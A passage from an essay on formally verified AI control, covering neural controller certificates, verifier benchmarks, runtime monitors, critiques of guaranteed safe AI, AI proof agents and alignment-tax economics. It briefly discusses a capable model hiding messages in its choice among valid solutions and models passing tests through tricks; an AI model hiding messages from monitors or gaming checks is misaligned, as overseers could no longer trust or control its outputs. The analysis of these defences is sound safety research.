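Žikelić and colleagues train two neural networks, one as the controller and one as the certificate, each with two hidden layers of 128 units. Training penalises the networks wherever a condition fails at a sampled state. A separate program then checks that the conditions hold with a small margin at every point of a grid covering the whole state space. The margin depends on the grid spacing and on how fast the dynamics and the two networks can change. This extends the 20-cell argument to more dimensions. Any failures go back into the training data, the grid gets finer, and the loop repeats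 until the check succeeds or three hours have passed.

The number of rounds depends on the problem. *Formal Synthesis of Lyapunov Neural Networks* (2020) gives an example that finishes in the third round. The method uses an SMT solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical and arithmetical constraints has a solution. The solver searches for a state that violates the Lyapunov conditions, and if it proves that none exists, the certificate is valid.

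Žikelić and colleagues proved that their learned controllers succeed with a probability of at least 93.3% on a simple two-dimensional system, 92.1% when balancing an inverted pendulum and 90.4% when steering around two obstacles. The actual probabilities may be higher, but a guarantee of no more than one failure in ten is of little use in aviation.

They also tried to verify existing controllers. With the controller held fixed, the search for a certificate failed on all three tasks. When the loop could also adjust the controller, it succeeded on two of them, with proven probabilities of 96.7% and 80.9%. The starting controllers had deliberately been given little training, so some may have been unsafe. Even so, training a verifiable controller appears to be much easier than verifying one that somebody else has trained.

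### What happens when the state has more variables

The grid limits how far the proof scales, because the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. With 20 cells along each dimension, two dimensions need 400 cells, six need 64 million and twelve need about 4 × 10¹⁵. At a million cells per second, the six-dimensional check would take about a minute and the twelve-dimensional one about 130 years. Halving the width of the cells in twelve dimensions would multiply their number by 4,096.

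Even a system as ordinary as a quadrotor can have twelve dimensions. *Micro Neural Policies for Safe Real-Time Robotic Control* (2026) describes one by its position, attitude, linear velocity and angular velocity, with three numbers for each. The paper checks its controllers statistically, from sampled runs, which avoids the grid but gives a level of confidence rather than a proof.

Researchers have several ways to avoid checking so many cells, and each one gives something up.

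Bound propagation computes the range of a network's outputs over a box of inputs in one pass. The crudest version handles each range separately. In the worked example, x lies between −1 and 1 and u between −0.5 and 0.5, so x + u lies between −1.5 and 1.5. Adding the disturbance raises the upper bound to 1.6, and the proof fails although the system is safe, because the calculation doesn't account for u pushing against x.

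α,β-CROWN, the verifier that Li and colleagues describe, keeps track of such connections by carrying straight-line formulas through the network in place of separate ranges. With u kept as −0.5x, it gets the correct ceiling of 0.6. Real networks aren't straight lines, so the verifier encloses each curved or kinked part between two lines. A common unit called a ReLU outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. For inputs between −1 and 1, the upper line passes through 0.5 at the point where the true output is 0. These errors build up from layer to layer. The final bound is always valid, but it can be too loose to prove something true.

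*Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) notes that range-based methods often give useless bounds over large regions, while SMT solvers scale poorly to larger problems. It instead bounds how sharply the function curves, which requires networks built to be smooth.

Branch and bound tightens loose bounds by cutting the box into smaller ones. In the worked example, even the crude method succeeds after two rounds of cuts. The ceiling is 1.6 for the whole safe set, 1.1 for the worse half, which is still too high, and 0.85 for the worst quarter, which is low enough. Cutting also helps with ReLUs, because a unit is exactly linear on any box where its input is always positive or always negative.

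The verifier cuts only where it has to, so it usually needs far fewer boxes than a uniform grid, and a graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of them at once. But the number of cuts can still explode on hard problems, so users set a time limit and accept "unknown" as the result if time runs out.

Faster checking alone adds only a few dimensions to the systems that can be verified. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (2025) extended α,β-CROWN to systems that change continuously, and verified them 40 to 10,000 times as fast as dReal, a well-known SMT solver. But on a grid with 20 cells per dimension, each added dimension multiplies the number of cells by 20, so even a 10,000-fold speed-up allows only about three more dimensions.

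Another way to reduce the work is to learn the certificate as a neural network. Training can favour networks whose values change slowly, so that a coarser grid is enough. Neural networks can also take more varied shapes than the polynomials required by sum-of-squares programming, an older method that searches for the certificate by exact optimisation and gets slow in high dimensions. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026) also expands the certified region step by step instead of trying to prove everything at once.

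However, training may never find a certificate, and that failure doesn't establish whether the system is unsafe. *Neural Model Checking* (2024), which uses tiny networks as certificates for hardware designs, points out that a large enough network could in theory always succeed by acting as a lookup table for every state. That would bring back the computation the method was meant to avoid.

Composition divides the problem into parts. If a twelve-dimensional system splits into two six-dimensional halves, the grids need 128 million cells in total instead of 4 × 10¹⁵. But the proof for each half must then treat the other half as a disturbance and allow for its worst behaviour, so it can fail even when the whole system is safe.

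One can also divide a task over time. *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees* (2023) breaks a complicated task into simpler ones, each with its own reach-avoid supermartingale, and combines their guarantees. The chances of failure add up, so five stages that are each proven to succeed with 99% probability guarantee only about 95% for the whole sequence.

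The largest savings come from special structure in the system. Alavi and colleagues study monotone systems, in which raising any state variable or input never lowers any part of the next state. For these systems, checking the highest and lowest corners of each cell is enough, and under some conditions on how the cells are chosen, the number of simulator runs grows only in proportion to the number of dimensions. They certified a network of 13,659 oscillators in about 13 minutes and a traffic model with 1,000 states in about 9 minutes. A model of protein production with 1,000 states took nearly four hours.

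Two existing methods used for comparison failed to finish even a three-dimensional version of one test within 12 hours. Those methods may have been a poor fit for that test, since other researchers have verified larger systems.

The restriction is serious, though. Raising a variable must also never make an unsafe state safe. Even the worked example fails this condition, because −1.1 is unsafe and 0 is not. Alavi and colleagues argue that any system can be embedded in a larger monotone one, but the oscillator and traffic models were already monotone. Several of the oscillator networks copy the layout of standard power grids, but the only requirement was that no oscillator's angle gets too large. The grid controller in the opening example would have to meet a much longer list of requirements, because an operator has to respect limits on voltages, lines and generators.

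### Measured limits in 2025 and 2026

Researchers compare verification tools every year in a competition called VNN-COMP. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and a tool must prove the property or find a counterexample. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), reports eight teams, 16 regular sets of problems and 9 additional sets. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), reports eleven teams, 24 regular sets and 6 additional ones.

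α,β-CROWN won in 2026. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 regular problems (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Some of the problems are easy, however. A deliberately minimal tool, entered as a baseline, settled 1,551 of them, though only 544 of its answers were proofs.

The problems vary enormously in size:

| Problem set | Parameters in the network | Inputs | What the property covers | Average time limit |
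|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability of a quadrotor controller | 275 | 6 | Ring-shaped regions around the target state | about 30 seconds |
| Safety certificates for control tasks | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | The entire state space | about 90 seconds |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | Part of the state space | 116 seconds |
| AC optimal power flow | 4,000–680,000 | 22–402 | Small changes to one pattern of demand | 10 minutes |
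| Image recognition | 138 million | 150,000 | Small changes to the pixels of one image | 20 minutes |

The image network has about half a million times as many parameters as the quadrotor controller, so parameter count isn't what keeps verified controllers small. The property checked for the image network covers only images close to a single picture, whereas a safety certificate has to hold at every state the system might reach. That is harder to verify, and the networks people attempt it on are tiny. Even the quadrotor in the table is a simplification. Its dynamics are a small neural network trained to approximate a drone's motion in two dimensions, so a proof about it doesn't apply directly to a real drone.

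Even the best verification tool can fail on networks trained to be easy to verify. Ladner and colleagues describe a test of that tool, α,β-CROWN, on 60,000 questions about six such image classifiers, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per question. It ran out of time on 2,994 questions (5%). The timeout rate was highest, at 14%, for a wider version of a network whose own rate was under 7%. Training for a stronger guarantee also lowers accuracy, which is an alignment tax. One design's accuracy on ordinary images fell from 84% to 57% when training had to protect against pixel changes four times as large.

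Recent work on learned controllers for systems without monotone structure involves far fewer variables than the 13,659 oscillators. *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (2026) verified a controller for a quadrotor with ten state variables, using a network with two hidden layers of 32 neurons. It proved contraction, which means that trajectories from different starting points draw closer together. In simulations, some trajectories left the region that the proof covers and came back, although nothing guaranteed that they would.

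Random disturbances make the problem even harder. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) found certificates for random systems with three to five dimensions where an earlier method had found none.

The verifiers can also be wrong. Eight of the 13 tools in the 2026 competition gave at least one incorrect answer or failed to supply a counterexample they claimed to have found. The winner did so once, and the fourth-place tool did so 94 times. Rounding is part of the difficulty, since most verification methods assume exact arithmetic while computers round every result, which can change the answer in borderline cases. Ladner and colleagues name a long-term goal of requiring tools to output a proof that others can check. A regulator would presumably want such a proof before relying on a claim that a controller is verified.

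The runner-up in 2026, Vibecheck, scored 3% less than α,β-CROWN and had no incorrect answers on record. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant. General-purpose models are thus already making verification tools easier to build, for frontier firms as much as for anyone else.

### Runtime assurance

A company can avoid verifying its main controller by using runtime assurance, in which a monitor checks every action the controller proposes. If the monitor can't show that an action is safe, it hands control to a simpler, verified backup controller. Žikelić and colleagues call this arrangement "shielding", a common term in reinforcement learning research.

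In the worked example, the backup is the rule u = −0.5x, and the monitor accepts a proposed action only if x + u is between −0.9 and 0.9. The disturbance adds at most 0.1, so an accepted action keeps the next state within the safe set. If the monitor rejects the action, the backup keeps the next state between −0.6 and 0.6. When x is 0.8, a proposal of u = 0.05 gives x + u = 0.85, so the monitor accepts it. A proposal of u = 0.3 would give 1.1, so the monitor rejects it and the backup applies −0.4 instead. The proof does not depend on the main controller, which could have billions of parameters or be badly trained.

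This removes the difficulty of verifying a large network, but many state variables still make verification hard. For a realistic system, the monitor needs the region of states from which the backup can still keep the system safe, and finding that region takes a barrier certificate for the backup. This is easier than before because the backup can be very simple, but the region has as many dimensions as the system, and the monitor must also compute the possible next states fast enough to intervene.

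A safe backup must exist. A heating system can simply switch off, but an aircraft has to keep flying and a grid has to keep supplying power, so their backups must themselves be competent controllers.

The monitor also reduces performance somewhat. It never lets the main controller aim above 0.9, even if the most profitable operating point is 0.97, as it might be on a power line that earns more the closer it runs to its limit. If the engineers distrust their world model and allow for disturbances of up to 0.5, the monitor must reject any action that takes x + u beyond 0.5. The backup still works, but the main controller loses almost half its range. If the real disturbance then reaches 0.6, the system can leave the safe set even if the monitor works as designed.

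Žikelić and colleagues also point out that some versions for random systems offer only a statistical guarantee at each step. The errors add up over time, so these versions are unsuitable for a controller that must run for years.

Where a good backup controller exists, runtime assurance is probably the easiest way to prove that a system with a powerful controller is safe. It also lets a utility buy the monitor and the backup from a verification company and the main controller from a frontier firm.

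## What carries over from a verified controller to a general-purpose model

A company with a verified controller in a control room also has a world model of the process, a written specification, software that finds and checks certificates, a runtime monitor, and engineers who know how to get such a system approved. In his 2024 thesis for ARIA, Dalrymple called for "general-purpose methods to train special-purpose policies", where a policy is a rule for choosing actions, such as a controller. He expected the methods to carry over to many fields, though each policy they produced would do only one job.

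### Which parts a company could reuse

The trained controller is of no use outside its niche. Even a utility with a different grid would have to train a new network, and nothing in the old one would help a general-purpose model with tasks such as answering email.

The world model can be reused within its own field, which Dalrymple and colleagues count as an advantage over testing. A developer who relies on tests has to rerun them for every new AI system, whereas one with a world model and a specification can check each new system against them with much less extra work. But this doesn't especially favour the company that built the world model. If a frontier firm offered a controller for the same grid, the utility could use the same equations to check it.

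World models of different fields can also be combined. In Dalrymple's example, a lockdown in an epidemic model would change electricity demand in a grid model. But even a hundred such models combined would not include the people who act on a general assistant's advice. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both highly accurate and easy to interpret. They propose instead to give the verifier a set of things people might do and require it to cover all of them. This works well for electricity, because total demand stays within a known range whatever individual customers do. But a person might do almost anything with a chatbot's advice. If the world model allows for all of it, almost any answer could lead to harm, so the verifier has to reject nearly all of them.

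Most of the specification does not carry over either, because a voltage limit, for example, is irrelevant to a coding assistant. A few requirements are more portable. "Nobody can log in without the right credentials" applies to many computer systems, and Dalrymple and colleagues list it among the easier properties to specify and prove.

The practice of writing specifications carries over better than the specifications themselves. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend stating requirements for the whole system when the parts are hard to specify. Nobody can formally define what it means to recognise a pedestrian correctly, but an engineer can require that a self-driving car not hit anyone. Similarly, a developer could specify what an AI agent may do to a company's database without defining a good answer to a customer.

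The mathematics behind certificates applies to any system with a state and a rule for what happens next. But nobody has such a rule for the surroundings of a general-purpose model, and the methods that can handle thousands of variables work only on systems with special structure. So a company could reuse its certificate methods on another physical process, and probably on others after that, but couldn't apply them directly to a chatbot.

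A proof checker carries over completely, at least if it checks full logical proofs and not just one type of certificate. It confirms that each step of a proof follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, so the same checker works for a theorem about voltages and one about a sorting program. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that a few hundred lines of human-written code can do this, however hard the proof was to find.

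The idea of a runtime monitor carries over, but each monitor needs its own test for safe actions and its own backup. Finding a backup can be easier for software than for an aircraft or a grid, because a coding agent can usually stop, leave the code as it was and ask a person. But this works only for actions that can be undone, which excludes sending an email to customers. The test for safe actions is also a specification, so writing it involves the same difficulties as writing any other specification.

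Engineering practice transfers easily because people take it with them when they change jobs. Engineers who have certified a controller know how to write down assumptions, track which proof covers which version, and watch for data that doesn't fit the world model. These skills would be useful at a frontier firm, which is free to hire those engineers.

### Proofs about an open-ended system

A proof about a controller needs a bounded set of states, a specification that everyone concerned accepts, and a world model that includes everything relevant. A general-purpose model that answers any question from anyone has none of these.

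Even a one-variable controller has infinitely many states, but a proof can cover them all when nearby states lead to nearby actions, because one evaluation can then stand for a whole cell of states. Prompts to a language model can't be grouped this way. Adding the word "not" can reverse an instruction, so a good answer to one prompt proves nothing about a prompt that differs by a single word. There are also too many prompts to check one by one. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ prompts of 1,000 tokens.

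Nora Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) answers two critics who have raised objections of this kind. Andrew Dickson published an essay in 2024 on the limits of formal verification. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintained a popular tool for testing Python programs, gave a talk called *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He likes formal verification but thinks many papers on its use in AI safety claim too much.

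Dickson's basic objection is that a proof covers only a model of the world. He gives the example of the Perseverance lander, which reached Mars in 2021. Its engineers had a guarantee that the onboard software would run as designed, but no proof that the landing would succeed, or even that a faulty transistor wouldn't stop the program. Ammann accepts that every guarantee concerns a model, but replies that the model only has to be cautious, not exact. For example, a prediction that a temperature will stay below 50 can be true even if nobody knows the temperature. Such a model, called a sound overapproximation, allows for everything that can happen and perhaps for some things that can't.

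Ammann is right about controllers. The one-variable example in the last section used the same method, letting the disturbance take any value between −0.1 and 0.1. The example also answers Dickson's further objection that a proof would need complete data on the starting conditions, since its proof covered every starting point in the safe set. But allowing for more possibilities in a model reduces what anyone can prove from it. Hatfield-Dodds, in a comment on Ammann's reply, called it "risible" to claim that useful models of this kind are feasible. That is too harsh on controllers, where working examples exist, although most are small. Ammann doesn't claim that such models are feasible for chatbots. She says that natural language is too open a domain for anyone to specify safety formally.

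Hatfield-Dodds's first complaint is that even a model with only a few billion parameters is far too large for verification tools to prove anything useful about, and that a proof that treats the computer's rounded numbers as exact is irrelevant to the real network. Ammann largely agrees, but answers that the proofs in guaranteed safe AI are only about what a large model's outputs would do in the world model, not about its weights. This settles the technical dispute, but it matters for competition because at most particular uses of the general-purpose model become verified products, never the model itself.

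Hatfield-Dodds also objects that a world model only moves the problem, because somebody then has to show that the world model is right. He would prefer to spend the time listing the threats directly. Ammann replies that every approach to safety rests on assumptions about the world, and that a written world model lets other people inspect them. This is a good answer for a grid, because an inspector can compare the equations with measurements and find where they go wrong. For a general assistant, the list of assumptions would probably be too long for anyone to inspect, and most of them would concern people.

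Both critics objected to a proposal by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro to put safety proofs on DNA synthesis machines. Hatfield-Dodds said that proving a sequence harmless to humans would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Ammann thinks a cruder test would be enough. It would compare every protein that a virus codes for with every protein on the surface of human cells, and reject the virus if any pair might let it into a cell. This would also rule out some useful gene therapies. Omohundro, commenting on Ammann's reply, suggested an even simpler approach in which a biosafety board lists the permitted sequences and the machine must provably make nothing else.

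Omohundro's version is by far the easiest to verify, because comparing a sequence with a list requires almost no knowledge of biology. It is also the most restrictive, since the machine can't make anything that the board hasn't already approved. Proofs for open-ended systems tend to become feasible in the same way, through limits on what the system can do.

Dickson also doubts that guarantees could hold for more than short periods. Ammann replies that short periods are enough with a form of runtime assurance, because the monitor only has to keep showing that the backup could still recover the system a couple of steps later. This is again convincing for a grid or a drone, whose physical state a backup can steer back to safety, but much less so for an assistant that has already given its advice.

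Hatfield-Dodds's strongest point may be that advocates talk about closed, well-understood domains when they discuss the approach's feasibility, but about the dangers of AI in general when they discuss its importance. Ammann answers that proofs in narrow domains would still make power grids and other infrastructure harder to attack, which would leave society less exposed to dangerous AI. That is a sensible reason to fund the work, but it gives no reason to expect that success with grids will make a verified general assistant easier to build.

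### Starting from a frontier model

Verified AI doesn't have to grow upwards from a grid controller. Dalrymple's thesis starts at the other end, with a frontier model that already has general abilities, and makes several copies of it for different purposes:

- One copy, with further training, helps human experts write the world model and the specification.
- Another searches for proofs that a simple checker can confirm.
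- A third becomes the controller, after a process that may shrink it or train a smaller network to imitate it, so that the result is easy to verify.

The first two copies keep most of their general abilities, and a developer can reuse them for the next application. The third loses most of its breadth to make a proof possible. The process therefore turns a general-purpose model into a narrow controller each time.

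Ammann argues that single applications may be narrow, but the workflow that produces them is general, and many applications together could cover a wide range of fields. However, if each new field needs £5 million of modelling and specification, 200 fields cost £1 billion. A frontier firm that improves its model gets some improvement in all 200 at once. AI assistance would lower the cost per field, but it would do so for anyone with access to a good model, and the frontier firms have the best ones.

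Omohundro prefers to leave the frontier model as it is and put a "gatekeeper" between it and the world. The model can do any computation, but it must deliver both a solution and a proof that the solution meets the specification. The gatekeeper checks the proof, which takes little computation, and blocks any solution whose proof fails. A small company could build such a product without catching up with the frontier, because it could rent a frontier model to produce the solutions and proofs. This is the best answer to the worry that verified AI would have to rebuild general capability from scratch.

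However, the customer gets only the answers that the frontier model can prove acceptable. Another commenter on Ammann's reply, who had done part of a PhD in program synthesis, asked what fraction of economically valuable work would still be possible under this restriction. The reply contains no estimate. Suppose people can write an adequate specification for 30% of the work they want from a model, measured by value, and the model finds a proof in time for half of that. The gatekeeper then lets through 15% of the value. Dalrymple's thesis assumes that the figure after a successful programme would be 20% of the profit from unconstrained AI, but that number is an input to a game-theoretic model, not a measurement.

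A very capable model might hide a message in its solutions, for instance by choosing among equally good ones according to a code. To prevent this, Ammann proposes requiring a proof that the solution is the only correct one. The model can then only give that solution or refuse, which conveys at most one bit. If 1,024 different schedules would all be acceptable, the choice among them could carry ten bits. The developer would have to add requirements until only one schedule was left, or accept a ten-bit limit, which Ammann's proposal allows. This seems workable for a delivery schedule, but it would rule out most writing, because a letter has an enormous number of acceptable versions.

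Omohundro claims that a powerful AI restricted to formal problems, with formal proofs of its answers, could solve any problem that humans want solved. Hatfield-Dodds expects that machine learning will still outperform anything with an explicit specification on some tasks, and that somebody will have to deal with the risks there. He is probably right that such tasks will remain, and they are a commercial problem as well as a safety problem. A company that sells only proven answers has to send its customers to a competitor for these tasks, whereas a frontier firm can sell proven answers where proofs exist and ordinary answers everywhere else.

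### Frontier models that write proofs

General-purpose models have become very good at the work that verification companies do. Much of the evidence comes from Lean, a programming language in which people or AI systems can write mathematical statements and proofs. A small program called the kernel checks each proof. In *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification*, Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues (2026) connected Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to Lean without training it further.

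In their system, EasyProver, an agent that gets stuck on a proof can create copies of itself to try other strategies or prove intermediate results, and those copies can create more. Each copy reports only what it found, so its failed attempts don't fill up the parent agent's memory. The hardest proofs took more than 300 agents. An agent can't make its task easier, because the system freezes the statement and accepts a proof only after a separate check that it is complete and adds no unauthorised assumptions.

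| Test | What the system has to prove | Result |
|---|---|---|
| PutnamBench | Problems from a university mathematics competition | 669 of 672 proved |
| NTP4VC | Correctness conditions from industrial software | 588 of 600 proved, 9 shown to be false |
| VERINA | Properties of small programs | All 189 proved or shown to be false |
| CLEVER | Properties of small programs | 113 of 143 proved or shown to be false |
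| AEGIS | Properties of newly generated programs | 1,054 of 2,000 proved |

In an earlier study that Ganguly and colleagues use for comparison, general language models proved less than 2% of NTP4VC's conditions and specialised provers no more than 3%, with eight attempts at each condition. Ganguly and colleagues did not run Claude with Lean but without their system, so their results don't show how much of the improvement came from the model. They also can't rule out that Claude's training data included informal solutions to some of the competition problems, which would make the results less impressive, though the proofs would still be correct.

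AEGIS is a harder alternative to tests that have become too easy. An AI agent writes solutions to programming exercises in Rust, a language popular for reliable software. A tool translates them into Lean, and another agent writes properties for EasyProver to prove. The proofs must handle details that mathematicians can ignore, such as numbers that grow too large for the memory set aside for them. EasyProver had 30 minutes for each property. It proved 84% of those about unusual inputs. It did worst, at 31%, on those that set out a full contract for what the program should do, which are the ones a customer would most want proved.

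The comparison also includes Logical Intelligence, which aims its products at energy infrastructure and chip verification and reports a score of 100% on VERINA. EasyProver, using a frontier model that anyone can rent, also solved every task. A specialist may still be cheaper or faster, but on this test it can't prove more than EasyProver.

All these tests supply the statement to prove, but somebody has to write it, and *SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) shows how much depends on it. Claude Opus 4.8 was given 500 real issues in Python projects and fixed 85.0% of them, according to hidden tests. When other AI agents searched for inputs that broke the fixes, only 58.2% held up.

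Ma and colleagues then gave the model a correct formal specification for each issue, and its success rate on the hidden tests rose to about 95%. Some of the gain came from knowing where to make the change, since that information alone raised the rate to 88.2%. When the model had to write its own specification and verify its code against that, the rate stayed between 83.8% and 85.6%, depending on the verification tool. Only 56% of the specifications it wrote passed an audit.

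One of the issues concerned a histogram that ran off the edge of its plot. The correct specification requires the plot's bounding box to contain every point and each side of the box to touch at least one point. Without the second requirement, a program that always returned an enormous box would pass. But the model seldom made that kind of mistake. Usually it specified some of the functions correctly and missed other behaviour the fix required.

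A real project wouldn't get the full benefit of the correct specifications, because Ma and colleagues' system wrote them with access to the right fix and the hidden tests. Neither exists when an engineer starts work on a new problem.

These results bear on another part of the argument between Dickson and Ammann. Dickson accepted that AI would help with proofs, but thought the greatest difficulties came earlier, in modelling and specification. Ammann expected AI to help with those as well, for example by finding surprising consequences of a draft specification. Ammann was right to expect fast progress on proofs. She cited a rise from 26% to 63% in one year on miniF2F, a set of mathematics problems, and reported scores have since reached 100%. Dickson's caution about specifications has so far held up better than Ammann's optimism.

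Software is also easier to verify than most systems, because a program's text determines nearly all of its behaviour. Ma and colleagues still could not verify all the code that a fix relies on, so they wrote down what the unchanged functions were supposed to do and tested those assumptions on many inputs. A power grid is also affected by weather and ageing equipment, so its engineers would have to assume much more.

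### Proof checking as a training signal

Frontier firms have a reason to care about proof checkers even if they never sell proofs, because checkers can score a model's attempts in reinforcement learning. This method trains the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely, and it needs a very large number of scores. Human experts are slow and expensive, while a checker can run continuously. In Ganguly and colleagues' set-up, the proof checker Lean took about a fifth of a second to process a request once the software had loaded.

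A checker is also much less likely than a set of tests to accept a wrong answer. Suppose a model attempts a difficult kind of problem 10,000 times and gets it right 100 times, while the tests wrongly accept 5% of the other 9,900 attempts. The model is then rewarded for 595 attempts, of which 495, more than four-fifths, are wrong. These include any that passed through tricks the model has found. With a sound checker, only the 100 correct proofs earn a reward. The advantage is greatest on hard problems, where correct answers are rare, and frontier firms most want their models to learn to solve these problems.

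A false statement can be useful too, since the model can earn a reward by proving that it is false. Ganguly and colleagues use this to catch errors in automatically generated tasks. If one agent writes a property that is supposed to hold and another proves that it doesn't, the first has made a mistake. A laboratory could generate as many tasks as its computing budget allows and score them without a human expert. (If the prover can't decide either way, that task gives no signal.)

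The reward covers only what the formal statement covers. A model could learn to write flawless proofs of specifications that leave out half of what the user wanted, the weakness that Ma and colleagues found. Ganguly and colleagues suggest using their tasks for training but have not tried it. Proof writing is also quite narrow, so improving at it might not make a model better at drafting contracts. Frontier firms stand to gain the most in programming, which is closer to proof writing.

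Provers trained in roughly this way already exist. Ganguly and colleagues mention DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and Seed-Prover among the systems that improved through methods such as reinforcement learning. In 2024, Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a version intended to make verification cheaper, in which one model translates mathematics from ordinary language into formal statements, another tries to prove them, and both learn from the successes. The same training makes a model better at mathematics and programming, skills that a frontier firm can sell to customers who know nothing about safety specifications.

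### Who gains from an open tool

Anyone can use Lean for free, so if a niche company contributes a better way to prove that software is safe, every laboratory can adopt it, and a lot of software may become safer. Ammann thinks verified software might even end the cycle in which defenders patch one flaw and attackers find another. But in the notation of the first section, a and b rise together, so the gap stays the same.

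The rivals may gain more from a checker than the niche company does, even if the niche company invented it, so b could easily be larger than a. A frontier firm can use a checker to train its next model, to check code that the model writes for millions of customers, and to offer proofs as an extra feature. A company that sells grid controllers has fewer uses for it and far less computing power to devote to it.

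The assets that rivals can't easily copy are tied to the niche. A detailed world model of a utility's network may depend on confidential data and years of work with its engineers, so a competitor would need a long time to build one. That could protect the company's position in grid control well, but it wouldn't help the company sell general-purpose models.

A company could protect its technique for finding proofs by keeping it secret, at least for a while. But keeping the checker secret would defeat its purpose, because customers and regulators want a proof they can check without trusting the company that sold it.

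## Whether niche revenue and talent could pay the alignment tax

Money is the gain from a niche most likely to help verified AI more than its competitors, because rivals can copy a technique or download an open tool but can't spend a niche company's profits. Whether those profits could ever be enough depends on how fast frontier spending grows and what kind of alignment tax the company faces.

### Three kinds of tax

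Part of the tax is a fixed research cost. Somebody has to write a proof checker, build libraries of proven results and work out how to specify what a coding agent may do, but all later models can reuse this work. If it costs $500m, and a company can contribute $100m this year and double its contribution each year, the company will cover the full cost during the third year.

A proportional cost recurs with every model and grows with frontier spending. A developer might need extra training to keep each network easy to verify, or extra computing to find proofs about its outputs. Verification can also cause repeated delays. Apple has verified a library of encryption software, but its engineers have to be cautious about updates because audits take so long, according to the business magazine Inc. Russia. Such delays would affect a firm that releases a new model every few months more than most.

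A ceiling exists where nobody can build a verified version at any price. If nobody can write an adequate specification for a general assistant, no company can sell a verified one, however much money it has. A company can spend its money on research, and a breakthrough would turn the ceiling into an ordinary cost. But nobody knows what the breakthrough would cost, or whether a lack of money is what prevents it.

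For verified software, Lean's developers have already built a proof checker, but each new program still needs its own proofs, and nobody has formally defined what makes code easy for a colleague to understand.

The alignment tax may even be negative in some niches. Lanyon AI (2026), a startup with a team of Princeton mathematicians and physicists, claims that its agent writes provably correct simulation code at a tiny fraction of the computing cost of frontier models, because it works in a compact formal language. If the claim is right, the product needs no subsidy, but it does not lower the tax on a general assistant.

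### How long niche income would take to catch up

A company that keeps saving will eventually cover a fixed cost. To cover a proportional cost, its income has to catch up with a bill that is also growing. A short formula gives the time this takes:

- C is the yearly cost of staying at the frontier and k is the tax rate, so the tax is kC.
- R is the niche company's yearly revenue and s is the share it can reinvest, so it has sR to spend.
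- gC and gR are the yearly growth rates of C and R.

After t years the company has sR × (1 + gR)ᵗ to spend and the tax is kC × (1 + gC)ᵗ. If the company starts out short of money, the two become equal when

t = ln(kC / sR) / ln((1 + gR) / (1 + gC))

provided that gR is larger than gC. Otherwise the company never catches up.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that the tax is $2bn a year, the company can reinvest $0.1bn, and its revenue doubles every year.

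| Yearly growth in frontier cost | Years until the company can pay | Reinvested income it needs by then |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.3 | $2bn a year |
| 20% | 5.9 | $5.8bn a year |
| 50% | 10.4 | $136bn a year |
| 100% | never | – |
| 150% | never | – |

If the company's revenue and frontier costs both double every year, the company can pay a twentieth of the tax each year. If frontier costs grow by 150% a year instead, it can pay less than a fiftieth after five years.

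After ten years, a company that reinvests a fifth of its revenue would need sales of about $680bn a year. For comparison, *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the combined capital spending of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta at $720bn to $740bn for 2026. Grid control will not bring in that much. Niche revenue could realistically pay the alignment tax only if frontier spending slows soon.

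The formula also assumes that the company already has a frontier model and only has to pay to make it verifiable. A newcomer has to pay C as well. If C is $10bn and k is 20%, the tax is still $2bn, but the newcomer needs $12bn a year. At 50% growth in frontier costs, its wait rises from about 10 years to nearly 17.

However, a company can spend more than it earns if investors make up the difference. Anthropic spent $7.3bn on computing in 2025 with revenue of $4.6bn, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi's close reading of the company's filing to go public. If investors added $9 for every $1 the niche company reinvested, its wait in the 50% case would fall from about 10 years to 2.4.

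The best financial argument for starting in a niche is that a few hundred million dollars in sales might attract several billion in investment. But investors would want reason to think a verified general-purpose model would sell, and strong sales of grid controllers don't provide one. And if frontier costs grow faster than the company's revenue, investors have to cover a larger share of those costs every year.

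### What the frontier spends

Published estimates of C can differ by a factor of ten depending on what they include. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5bn on computing for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500m went on the final training runs of models it released. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models it never released. A developer that wants to lead has to find out what works, so the larger figure is the better guide to C.

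The final training run is still expensive. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts the estimated cost of the most expensive run to date, which has risen roughly tenfold since GPT-4 in 2023, to hundreds of millions of dollars.

Total computing bills are much larger. Anthropic spent nearly $10bn on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433m in all of 2023, according to *The finances of AI* by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* reports that these expenses rose by $14.4bn, or 329%, in the first nine months of 2026, which implies a total of about $18.8bn. That is consistent with adding the third-quarter figure to the nearly $9bn that Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026) reports for the first half.

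These bills include the cost of running models for customers, so they overstate the cost of developing one. A breakdown for 2026 would give a better value for C, but Denain and Wu point out that companies rarely disclose how they divide their computing.

The growth rate is less sensitive to what one counts, because every measure is rising fast:

- The tenfold rise in Poleg's chart works out at roughly a doubling every year.
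- In an earlier study of 45 frontier models, Epoch AI found that the cost of the final training run grew 2.4-fold a year.
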